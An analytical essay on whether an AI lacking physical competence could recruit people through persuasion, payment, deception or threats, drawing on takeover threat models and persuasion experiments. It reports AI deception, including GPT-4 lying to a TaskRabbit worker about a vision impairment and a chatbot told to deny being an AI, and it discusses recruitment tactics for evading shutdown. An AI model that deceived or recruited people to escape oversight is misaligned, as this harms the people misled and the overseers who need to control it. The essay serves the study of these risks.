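# Whether an AI that can persuade, hire or manipulate people needs physical and organizational competence of its own

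## The timing argument and the recruitment objection

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control over the world that people cannot reverse. Writers on AI safety have argued for at least twenty years over whether an AI would attempt a takeover and whether it could succeed. Most of today's leading systems are language models, programs that learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing and act by producing text, speech and computer commands. They have no bodies, but a takeover seems to require physical action, logistics, hardware and control of institutions such as firms, armies and ministries. Takeover competence means the abilities a takeover needs beyond skill at deceiving people.

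The timing argument holds that AI systems will learn to deceive before they learn to seize power, so people will first meet systems that lie to them and can do little else. During that period, people can catch these systems, study them and fix the methods that produced them. The recruitment objection is that an AI with influence over people can use their labor, warehouses and offices, so the safe period may be short or may never happen.

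### Weak deceivers first

The timing argument is easiest to examine as a reconstruction from claims that several writers have made separately:

1. Human text is full of deception, so a model that learns from text learns to deceive as a by-product.
2. A takeover also requires physical action, logistics, hardware and control of institutions.
3. Text teaches those things poorly.
4. So AI systems become good deceivers while they are still bad at taking over.

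The claim about deception has direct experimental support. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that language models developed an ability to deceive as a side effect of processing language, without anyone engineering it. A tentative explanation is that training text contains descriptions of deceptive behaviour, and a large enough model absorbs the strategies along with the descriptions. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the same point at an MIT conference on 3 May 2023, where he said he expected such systems to have learned manipulation from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote" (Fortune, 2023). Neither source shows how well a model can fool a wary adult with something to lose, which is much harder than understanding how a lie works.

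A takeover almost by definition takes more than lying, but people have disagreed about how much more. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 forum post on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, assumes that every takeover story must explain how an AI gets from existing on a computer to controlling physical resources, and asks readers to propose ways. One commenter points to Stuxnet, a computer worm that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Whoever made it could break the machines but could not remotely run the Iranian nuclear programme and put it to use. On that view, an AI capable of very successful sabotage would still lack most of the competence a takeover needs.

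The weakest part of the timing argument is the claim that text teaches physical and organizational skills poorly. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model can't learn abilities from its training text beyond those of the people who wrote it. This does little to support the claim, because quartermasters, site managers and party organisers write things down too. The paper also says that language models do not learn by trial and error. That supports the claim better, since much of running a warehouse or a ministry depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into written instructions. But this is less true now that developers also train models by rewarding them for success at tasks, such as writing software that works. This gives a model practice at whatever a computer can score, which includes a fair amount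 of planning but very little physical work such as unloading ships.

The 2023 paper also leaves open the order in which abilities develop, which the timing argument depends on. In a footnote to his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, grants that AI models have a different profile of strengths from humans but holds that they are "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension". If he is right, AI systems would develop physical and organizational competence themselves, without needing to recruit people for it. He gives no measurements to support his claim, and it is most believable for work done on a screen.

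People might also learn little during the safe period, because they learn from a weak deceiver only if it does something and gets caught. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a population of hostile AIs that mostly behave while they wait for a good opportunity, much as a rebellious population avoids isolated revolts that are bound to fail. He allows for scattered incidents but doubts they would stop the world from using AI. So even a long gap between deception and takeover competence could pass quietly. This worry is separate from the recruitment objection, which concerns whether the gap exists at all.

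### What the objection claims

A little notation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let $t_D$ be the date when AI systems become competent deceivers and $t_C$ the date when they have takeover competence of their own. The timing argument promises a safe period of length $t_C - t_D$. Now let $t_R$ be the date when an AI's own abilities, together with the abilities of the people it can recruit, suffice for a takeover. The safe period is then

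$$\min(t_C, t_R) - t_D.$$

Whether the timing argument holds depends on how early $t_R$ is. If recruits can do nothing that the AI could not do alone, $t_R$ equals $t_C$ and the argument holds. If recruits can supply everything the AI lacks, $t_R$ comes soon after the AI gains enough influence to recruit them.

For the second case, four things have to be true:

1. Strong influence over people arrives early, at about the time AI systems learn to deceive.
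2. This influence gets people to do things, as well as to think things.
3. An AI can assemble what people do into logistics, hardware and institutional control without having those skills itself.
4. It can do so on a sufficient scale before anyone stops it.

The claim that models develop the ability to influence people early relies on the timing argument. If novels teach a model to lie, they also teach it flattery, seduction and blackmail. But a model can be good at deceiving people and still be bad at recruiting them. It can deceive a supervisor about a test result with one false sentence, whereas recruiting a stranger takes the stranger's attention, some trust and usually something to offer.

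Persuading people to act is a separate step from changing their opinions, because acting may take time or money, or lead to a criminal record. The recruitment objection then depends most on the claim about assembly. Someone who knows nothing about shipping could try to build a shipping company by hiring people who do, but he would still have to know whom to hire, in what order, and how to tell when one of them is incompetent or stealing. In economic terms, the objection needs hired skill to be mostly a substitute for his own, replacing what he lacks, rather than a complement, worth little unless he also has some. Operating at a larger scale also raises the risk of exposure, since each recruit may talk.

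The safe period disappears only if all four claims hold. If people will carry out an AI's errands but the AI cannot combine them into anything large, the period remains but is more dangerous than the timing argument suggests.

### Where the objection comes from

The idea that an AI could act through people is much older than today's chatbots. The 2014 *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes an early version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In it, an AI that has already solved a very hard scientific problem finds one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into carrying out the one physical step it still needs, using a parcel delivered by courier. Yudkowsky also staged role-playing experiments in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk its keeper into releasing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated manipulating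 people as a general ability. Cold Takes recaps his list of a superintelligent AI's "cognitive superpowers", which includes hacking, planning, rapidly creating wealth and manipulating human psychology, which Bostrom called social manipulation.

Karnofsky argues that the danger does not depend on superpowers. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Using a colleague's estimates of training and running costs, he calculates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies would need property where nobody could switch them off. They could recruit human allies to rent it, through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge, and property in a human's name would attract little suspicion. Karnofsky defines defeat as people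 ending up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He treats manipulation as a means to that end, so misleading the public does not by itself count as defeat.

Amodei calls AIs' lack of physical bodies the best possible counterargument to the claim that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of a very capable AI, could take over the world. He first replies that such AIs could take control of existing robots and vehicles, or speed up robotics and build their own. He adds in a footnote that they could also "manipulate (or simply pay) large numbers of humans" to act for them in the physical world. His last reply is that effective control may not need a physical presence at all, since people already do plenty on behalf of others they have never met. Most employees of large companies do this, but they work within contracts, courts and chains of command that took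 a long time to build. Amodei does not discuss whether an AI could use these institutions unnoticed or would have to build its own.

None of these writers describes the weak deceiver of the timing argument. Yudkowsky's AI is a scientist beyond any human and needs hands, Bostrom's has every superpower at once, Karnofsky's can already do all the remote work in the economy, and Amodei's is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. Hinton came closest to joining the two debates when he said in 2023 that AI systems which cannot pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers". But in the same talk, as MIT Sloan reported, he said that the systems would be very good at manipulating people if they were much smarter than people. His example was that a person who can manipulate others can invade a building in Washington without going there. This is a strong example of influence at a distance,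 but it presupposes a leader with a large following, and a new AI system would first have to find its followers.

So the classic scenarios support a narrower conclusion than the objection needs. They make it plausible that lacking a body would not hold back an AI that can plan and organise better than people do. They do not show that an AI that plans badly could get people to do the planning as well. A commenter in the 2014 thread raised an early doubt about this, asking whether an AI chief executive would really control its company, since a chief executive can negotiate a merger but cannot order the staff to commit an atrocity.

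### Seven ways to get someone to act

For the recruitment objection, influence means any way of getting a person to act. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classifies influence for a moral purpose, and the kinds it names include rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. It omits ordinary payment and affection, probably because neither wrongs anybody in itself, but they are how most people get others to do most things for them.

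Researchers use the word "persuasion" in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses it for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that undermines a person's reasoning, and deception as a type of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the same scheme. Other researchers reserve the word for honest argument, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes. The honest sense is more useful for comparing ways to recruit people, so persuasion below means giving someone reasons they can weigh, and manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits their judgement. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each kind of influence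 works, not measured rates.

| Kind of influence | Everyday example | What the person knows | How long the help lasts | How likely a report is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion: giving reasons | A neighbour argues you into campaigning against a new road | The aim and the reasons | As long as the reasons hold up, possibly years | Low, unless the aim itself is alarming |
| Deception: causing a false belief | A "buyer" gets you to post a bicycle before the money arrives | A false story | Until the story breaks, often one act | Nil before discovery, then high, though embarrassment keeps some people quiet |
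| Manipulation: exploiting guilt, fear or haste | A cousin makes you feel selfish until you lend the car | Often that someone is pushing, less often why it works | One act or a few, with growing resentment | Low, since few people report a guilt trip |
| Payment: money or goods for a task | A stranger pays you to stand in a queue | The task and the price, often not the purpose | As long as the money | Low for dull tasks, higher for odd ones |
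| Threat: a penalty for refusing | A landlord hints at eviction unless you drop a complaint | The demand and the penalty | As long as the threat is credible | Fairly high, though fear can delay it |
| False authority: posing as someone with the right to give orders | A man in a reflective vest sends you to another car park | The order, and wrongly who gave it | Until somebody checks | Low before the check, high after it |
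| Attachment: affection or loyalty | An old friend asks for help with every house move | The relationship, perhaps not how one-sided it is | Months or years | Very low, since the helper protects the friend |

The rows overlap. A campaigner who presents only the facts that favour the campaign gives reasons but also distorts the listener's judgement, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* uses selective facts as its example of a case with no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion. False authority is a kind of deception, but it has its own row because it works on people who would never fall for an ordinary lie. They obey the role without examining the request. Real authority can have a similar effect. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), describe a patient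 who takes a drug without believing in it because refusing the doctor would be awkward. Someone posing as a doctor can exploit the same awkwardness.

Manipulation can work on people who notice it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples, which count against an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum that makes manipulation essentially hidden. Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, others as pressure that falls short of coercion, and some as either. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver place the limit of such pressure at the point where the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse. The distinction matters to a recruiter who wants to stay out of sight, because trickery fails once the target discovers it, while pressure can keep working in the open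 but lets the target know whom to complain about.

Joel Feinberg's version of the scale runs from compulsion down through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to the mildest form, the simple request. People give directions, hold doors and answer surveys because a stranger asks them to. To the extent that they would do the same for a chatbot, an AI needs hardly any skill in influence to obtain small favors, and the strength of its arguments would be a poor guide to what it can get done.

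Helpers also differ in whether they know that an AI is asking, what the task is for, and whether someone is manipulating their feelings or beliefs. A courier may know that the client is a chatbot but not what is in the box. A clerk may know exactly what a bank transfer pays for but wrongly believe that the finance director requested it. Both are unwitting helpers, people who do a task for an AI without knowing its purpose or without knowing that an AI set it. Of the two, only the clerk can expose the whole scheme with one phone call to a colleague. Dull tasks with an unstated purpose are safer for the recruiter, and they are common in ordinary commerce.

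The more a recruiter conceals, the less durable its influence tends to be. Deception and false authority conceal the most, but they last only until somebody checks. Persuasion and attachment can last for years, but the helper knows a good deal and has to go on approving of the cause or caring about the one who asks. Payment is a convenient middle option, since employees rarely ask what their work is ultimately for and employers rarely tell them. Honest recruitment is also possible, as in the sincere promises Karnofsky describes, and it may produce the most stubborn helpers because there is no lie for them to find out. Classifying kinds of influence by their morality obscures this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* makes the related point that rational persuasion can respect a person's judgement throughout and still lead to a harmful outcome.

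An AI could also get help without trying to change what the helper believes or feels. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the officer now has to admit him. Smith deceived the police but did not need to deceive the officer, who had no other choice. Noggle calls Smith's treatment of the police psychological manipulation and his treatment of the officer situational manipulation. He extends the second term to tactics such as redrawing electoral districts, which change the result without changing anyone's decision. Redrawing districts requires control of an institution, so it does not help a system that is still trying to acquire such control, whereas Smith needed only a water tower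 and police who did their job.

### An opinion, an act and a loyalty

Getting someone to agree, getting them to act once, and getting them to keep acting are different achievements, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the next. Under Robert Dahl's classic definition of power, which Noggle uses, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By that definition, changing someone's opinion does not count as power until it changes what they do.

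Persuasion studies have mostly measured opinions, typically by asking people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation and reporting the shift in percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions, in nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read information cards, which were also slanted. Afterwards all participants stated their belief again and faced two tasks with real-world stakes, one asking for an in-principle commitment and the other for a commitment of money.

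The model was able to shift both beliefs and behaviour. The amount of manipulation in its messages did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, which makes it harder to judge a system's influence from its transcripts. The tasks came straight after the conversation, while its effect was fresh, and measured only single acts, so they cannot show whether anyone would have done a second favour a month later.

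Standing loyalty means a person keeps acting on new requests without having to be won over each time, and keeps quiet about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises one way it might arise without any plan on the AI's part. People are forming stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, and some may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons. The report stresses that it is very uncertain how common such motives are and whether the people who have them could direct a future system to undermine human control.

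The recruitment scenarios differ greatly in what they require of these three. Yudkowsky's story needs one act from one person, and it doesn't matter if that person regrets it later. Amodei's many paid helpers need no loyalty either, as long as something competent plans their errands and checks that they are done. Karnofsky's allies hold servers and land in their own names for an AI that cannot go to court, so they could sell the property or call the police at any time.

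## How strongly AI systems persuade and how long it lasts

The recruitment objection depends on AI systems gaining strong influence over people early. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this for one kind of influence, argument in a text chat. Leading models now shift opinions further than the human experts researchers have paid to compete with them. But most of the shift disappears within months, and the experiments measured acts that required little of participants, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus.

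### The AI-box games

Long before any AI could hold a convincing conversation, Yudkowsky ran role-playing experiments called the AI-box games. He played an AI in a private online chat, and the other player, the gatekeeper, had sole power to release it. He played the first two games in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and both men let him out. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 in the first game, or $20 in the second, for not releasing the AI. By his own account, Yudkowsky offered no real bribes or threats and did not trick anyone into typing the words of release.

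In a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says he played three more games because people had started offering him thousands of dollars. He thought these opponents were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped playing.

The games prove little. The rules forbid both players to reveal what they said, so nobody else can judge whether a gatekeeper gave in because of a good argument, fatigue or a wish for an interesting evening. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics could not read the winning argument and insist that it would have failed on them. That is a fair worry, but it leaves outsiders with only the players' word for the result. There were also only five games, and the players were volunteers. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured confining advanced AI and said they could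 not imagine how it might persuade them, and such people have to care a lot about the question to volunteer. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules he wrote down after the second game also take away a gatekeeper's best defences. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper may not consult real friends, and the AI player supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, another player's account of losing as the AI, would respond to a real confined AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found the rules lacking for other reasons, rewrote them and claims two wins. If the players are honest, some people who feel sure that nobody could talk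 them into something are wrong. The games don't show how common such people are.

### AI against paid persuaders

In the first controlled comparisons, AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and a system that debated professionals could not match them. This had changed by the autumn of 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, report four studies run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people taking part in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, committing to a design and a method of analysis before collecting data.

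Three of the studies measured opinions in the usual way, with ratings before and after a conversation. Each online participant discussed a British policy proposal by text message with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without being told which, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers counted only the shift in opinion beyond the control group's. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information.

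The researchers gave the AI's human competitors many advantages. They first ran a three-week knockout tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also hired 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour for the study. Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

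| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

There is little sign that the human average hides a few exceptional persuaders. Among 275 people whose effects were estimated separately, the best shifted opinions by 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same studies. The AI was also more persuasive than people on all ten policy proposals.

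A shift of 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale still left many people unpersuaded. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans. The AI therefore failed to win over about half of its opponents, even though they had agreed to take part in the conversation for money.

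### Why the AI had the advantage

Coaching barely helped the debaters. For eight hours, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. They then used about 54 percent more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by one point, which the study could not distinguish from chance. Compared with the AI in the same study, the debaters' deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a calculation that pools all three opinion studies.)

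When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of under two points either way. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Their software counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number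 of all claims, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

This is good evidence that volume matters, and somewhat weaker evidence that the number of claims does. Slowing the AI changed its speed, how much it said and how many claims it made all at once, and the link with claims comes from comparing groups that differ in other ways too. It is also unclear why more claims would work better. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

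The result complicates the recruitment objection, because an AI posing as a human cannot send 300 words in under a second without giving itself away. Participants rated the slowed AI as more human-like. An AI that recruits people under a false identity would therefore have to slow down and lose most of its measured advantage, leaving it about as persuasive as a champion debater. That is still considerable skill, and the AI could use it in thousands of conversations at once.

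### From agreeing to acting

The fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations rather than opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Afterwards they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the same charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

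Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent. The difference of 14.7 points is almost 15 pence per person. The share of people who donated was only six points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the difference came from donors giving more. Participants had only just received the bonus, so the study provides little evidence about how much they would give from their own savings.

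*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

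The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, effects on support for the petition and on signing it were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Asking the model to pack its messages with information worked well on opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies gained 23.7 points. Other fairly successful methods were helping people plan when and how they would act and getting them to agree to small steps first.

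The opinion shifts also came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This makes recruitment easier in one respect, because an AI that needs helpers can look for people who already agree with some version of its cause, without having to change anyone's mind. But it also means that the leads over debaters and canvassers on the opinion scale are a poor guide to how many helpers an AI could recruit, because recruiters get the most from people who were nearly willing to help anyway.

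Chatbots can also influence what people choose when shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a free book from a large catalog, a random fifth of which had been secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of readers chose one, about as many as would by chance. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2 percent did. Merely listing the sponsored books first in the chat had no clear effect, so the increase came from what the chatbot said.

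Afterwards, readers could keep the book or take $1 instead. Roughly two thirds took the dollar, and the proportion did not differ reliably between the search page and the chatbots. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, because readers steered by the chatbot valued their books as much as the others did. It also suggests that little was at stake. The chatbot influenced a choice people had already come to make, between books they did not much want, which is very different from getting them to do something they had not planned to do.

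When the chatbot in the shopping study was told to hide its intentions, the share of readers choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Readers rarely noticed the steering in either case. A "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance made no significant difference to what they chose. Warnings seem to work better on politics, where *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that they reduced the effect of AI persuasion across two experiments with 3,208 people.

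Results are less consistent when an experiment measures more than one kind of commitment. Studies by Akbulut and colleagues compared a chat with Gemini 3 Pro to slanted information cards. The AI made people more willing to sign a petition but not reliably more willing to donate part of a $3 bonus to the same cause. In the financial task, it got more people to stake a bonus of about a dollar on an investment plan, but no more of them asked to see an adviser. In the health task, where people could give up their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, the AI had no significant effect on either measure. Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its political messages that contained appeals to fear, guilt and the like from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but won no more signatures than letting it choose its own methods.

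Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. The petition and fundraising experiments used participants in Britain, so their exact figures may not hold in other countries.

### A week with a false friend

All of these conversations were short, and the participants had no relationship with the persuader. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly connected to a university, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI.

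On the seventh day, the AI partner and the human partner each tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 percent (about ten people) complied with the AI's request and 18 percent (about four) with the human's. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One said of it afterwards, "it was almost addictive".

The number of claims cannot explain this result. The AI wrote messages of 10 to 30 words, made deliberate typing mistakes and waited minutes before replying. Volunteers praised it as a good listener, and when it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, they accepted its apology for being forgetful. A program can easily sustain this kind of attention, whereas a human partner gets bored.

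The trial is too small and uneven to show how large the advantage is. Six people account for the whole difference in compliance. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their regular work, so they were not comparable to professional fraudsters. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and one app may have been easier to sell. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the AI did not have to get a stranger to reply, which is the hardest part of a real fraud.

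The same paper contains stronger evidence that people will hand over large sums of money after long text conversations. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside criminal compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. New workers with no experience followed scripts, dropped targets who seemed poor or sceptical, and spent weeks or months on the rest. Victims often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages.

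But none of the insiders described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff took over for the final stage, when the victim had to hand over money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Access to AI models also still cost more than trafficked workers. So the frauds show that text can lead people to ruin themselves and that AI can already do much of the writing, but not whether AI could carry out the last step.

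### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up they had not preregistered. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policy rated the same proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI kept about 14 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent of theirs, though the human figure is too uncertain for a firm comparison.

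The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months after the conversation, participants in that study received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision.

Much of the persuasive effect may fade early. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports experiments in which Americans talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how supporters of the other party think. They felt warmer towards the other side afterwards, but most of the change faded within a week. The remaining effect, pooled over 1,467 people, was about an eighth of a standard deviation. It was about twice as large among more extreme partisans.

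It matters little that persuasion fades if a scheme needs only a single act. But a helper who holds a lease or a bank account for an AI has to stay willing for years, and a single conversation won't achieve that. An AI could easily keep talking to the same person every day, as the agent in the romance trial did for a week. It isn't yet known whether repetition maintains the effect, strengthens it or just becomes annoying, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

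### What a shift in agreement says about costly acts

No participant in these experiments was asked to risk a job or break a law, and researchers can't ethically ask that of people. Any estimate for such acts has to be extrapolated from low-stakes ones.

A simple model helps. Suppose people's willingness to do some act follows a bell curve, and a person acts if that willingness is higher than the act's cost, $c$. Measure both in standard deviations from the average willingness, and let a conversation raise everyone's willingness by $\delta$. The share of people whom the conversation newly brings to act is

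$$\Phi(c) - \Phi(c - \delta),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve that lies below $x$.

With $\delta = 0.3$, if half the population would do the act anyway ($c = 0$), the conversation adds about 12 people in every hundred, which is close to the effect in the first petition experiment. If the act is so costly that only about one person in 740 would do it unprompted ($c = 3$), the conversation adds about two people in every thousand. An experiment with a few hundred participants would not detect this effect, yet the conversation has more than doubled the number of people who act, and a million such conversations would produce about 2,000 extra helpers.

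So an effect that vanishes for demanding acts in an ordinary experiment could still matter to a recruiter who can talk to a great many people and needs only a few. The model also fits the finding that the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters, who were already close to the threshold. But it is only a rough guide, because its results at the far end depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for crimes.

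The model may overstate the AI's influence. A conversation can raise someone's enthusiasm for a cause without reducing their fear of prison. Experiments also offer the act on the next screen, while someone who has to travel, buy equipment or wait for dark has time to cool off and talk to a friend. Even mild effort reduced the AI's effect in the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants could earn more for the campaign by clicking a button up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only about two more times than the control group. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

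The results may also understate what an AI could do. The experiments limited it to a few minutes of talk with a stranger. A real recruiter could combine talk with payment, a false identity or weeks of friendship, and the fraud compounds show how far a patient combination of such methods can go with carefully chosen targets. The opinion scale measures none of this. A shift of 13 points is evidence that people will listen to an AI and take its arguments seriously, but it is very little evidence of what they would do for it if that required a real sacrifice.

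### The prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor

This gap affects a well-known sceptical forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Results from 2026 seem at first to refute this, since AI beat world-champion debaters at changing opinions and career canvassers at raising money.

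But those results test only the comparison with trained humans. Changing one's mind about a policy harms nobody in particular, and a person who gives 20 pence of an unexpected bonus to a children's charity may be glad to have done it. Salvi and colleagues' study of book buyers comes a little closer to testing harmful persuasion, because the chatbot was serving the seller. But the buyers got a free book that they valued as much as other readers valued theirs, and the study had no human salesperson for comparison. The romance trial did compare an AI with humans at deceiving people, but the humans were only lightly trained and the app did no damage.

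The mechanism also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI wins arguments by supplying many more facts, its advantage should be smallest where facts matter least, and in the petition experiments the fact-heavy approach was the least effective at getting people to act. But the AI that raised more money than the canvassers relied on facts about what donations achieve, so information can move people to act when it is about the act itself.

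A fair test would cover both halves of the prediction at once. Experienced salespeople and an AI could each try to talk people into a bad bet with their own money, which the researchers would refund afterwards. The investment task by Akbulut and colleagues was partly like this. Participants could keep a small bonus or stake it, and more of them staked it after talking to the AI than after reading cards. But the stake was about a dollar, the investment was not obviously bad, and no human made the same pitch.

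## Hiring people to do what software cannot

An AI that can pay people might get a lot done without being good at persuading or befriending them. A few real cases since 2023 make it possible to check this, though in most of them it takes some work to tell how much the AI did and how much the people around it did.

### One puzzle in 2023

Before releasing its model GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, test whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a trial in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal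 what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 did less by itself in the TaskRabbit test than most retellings suggest. Later in 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went back to ARC's own account and pointed out that the testers had suggested TaskRabbit and that a person had operated the website for the model. Overall, ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself without help.

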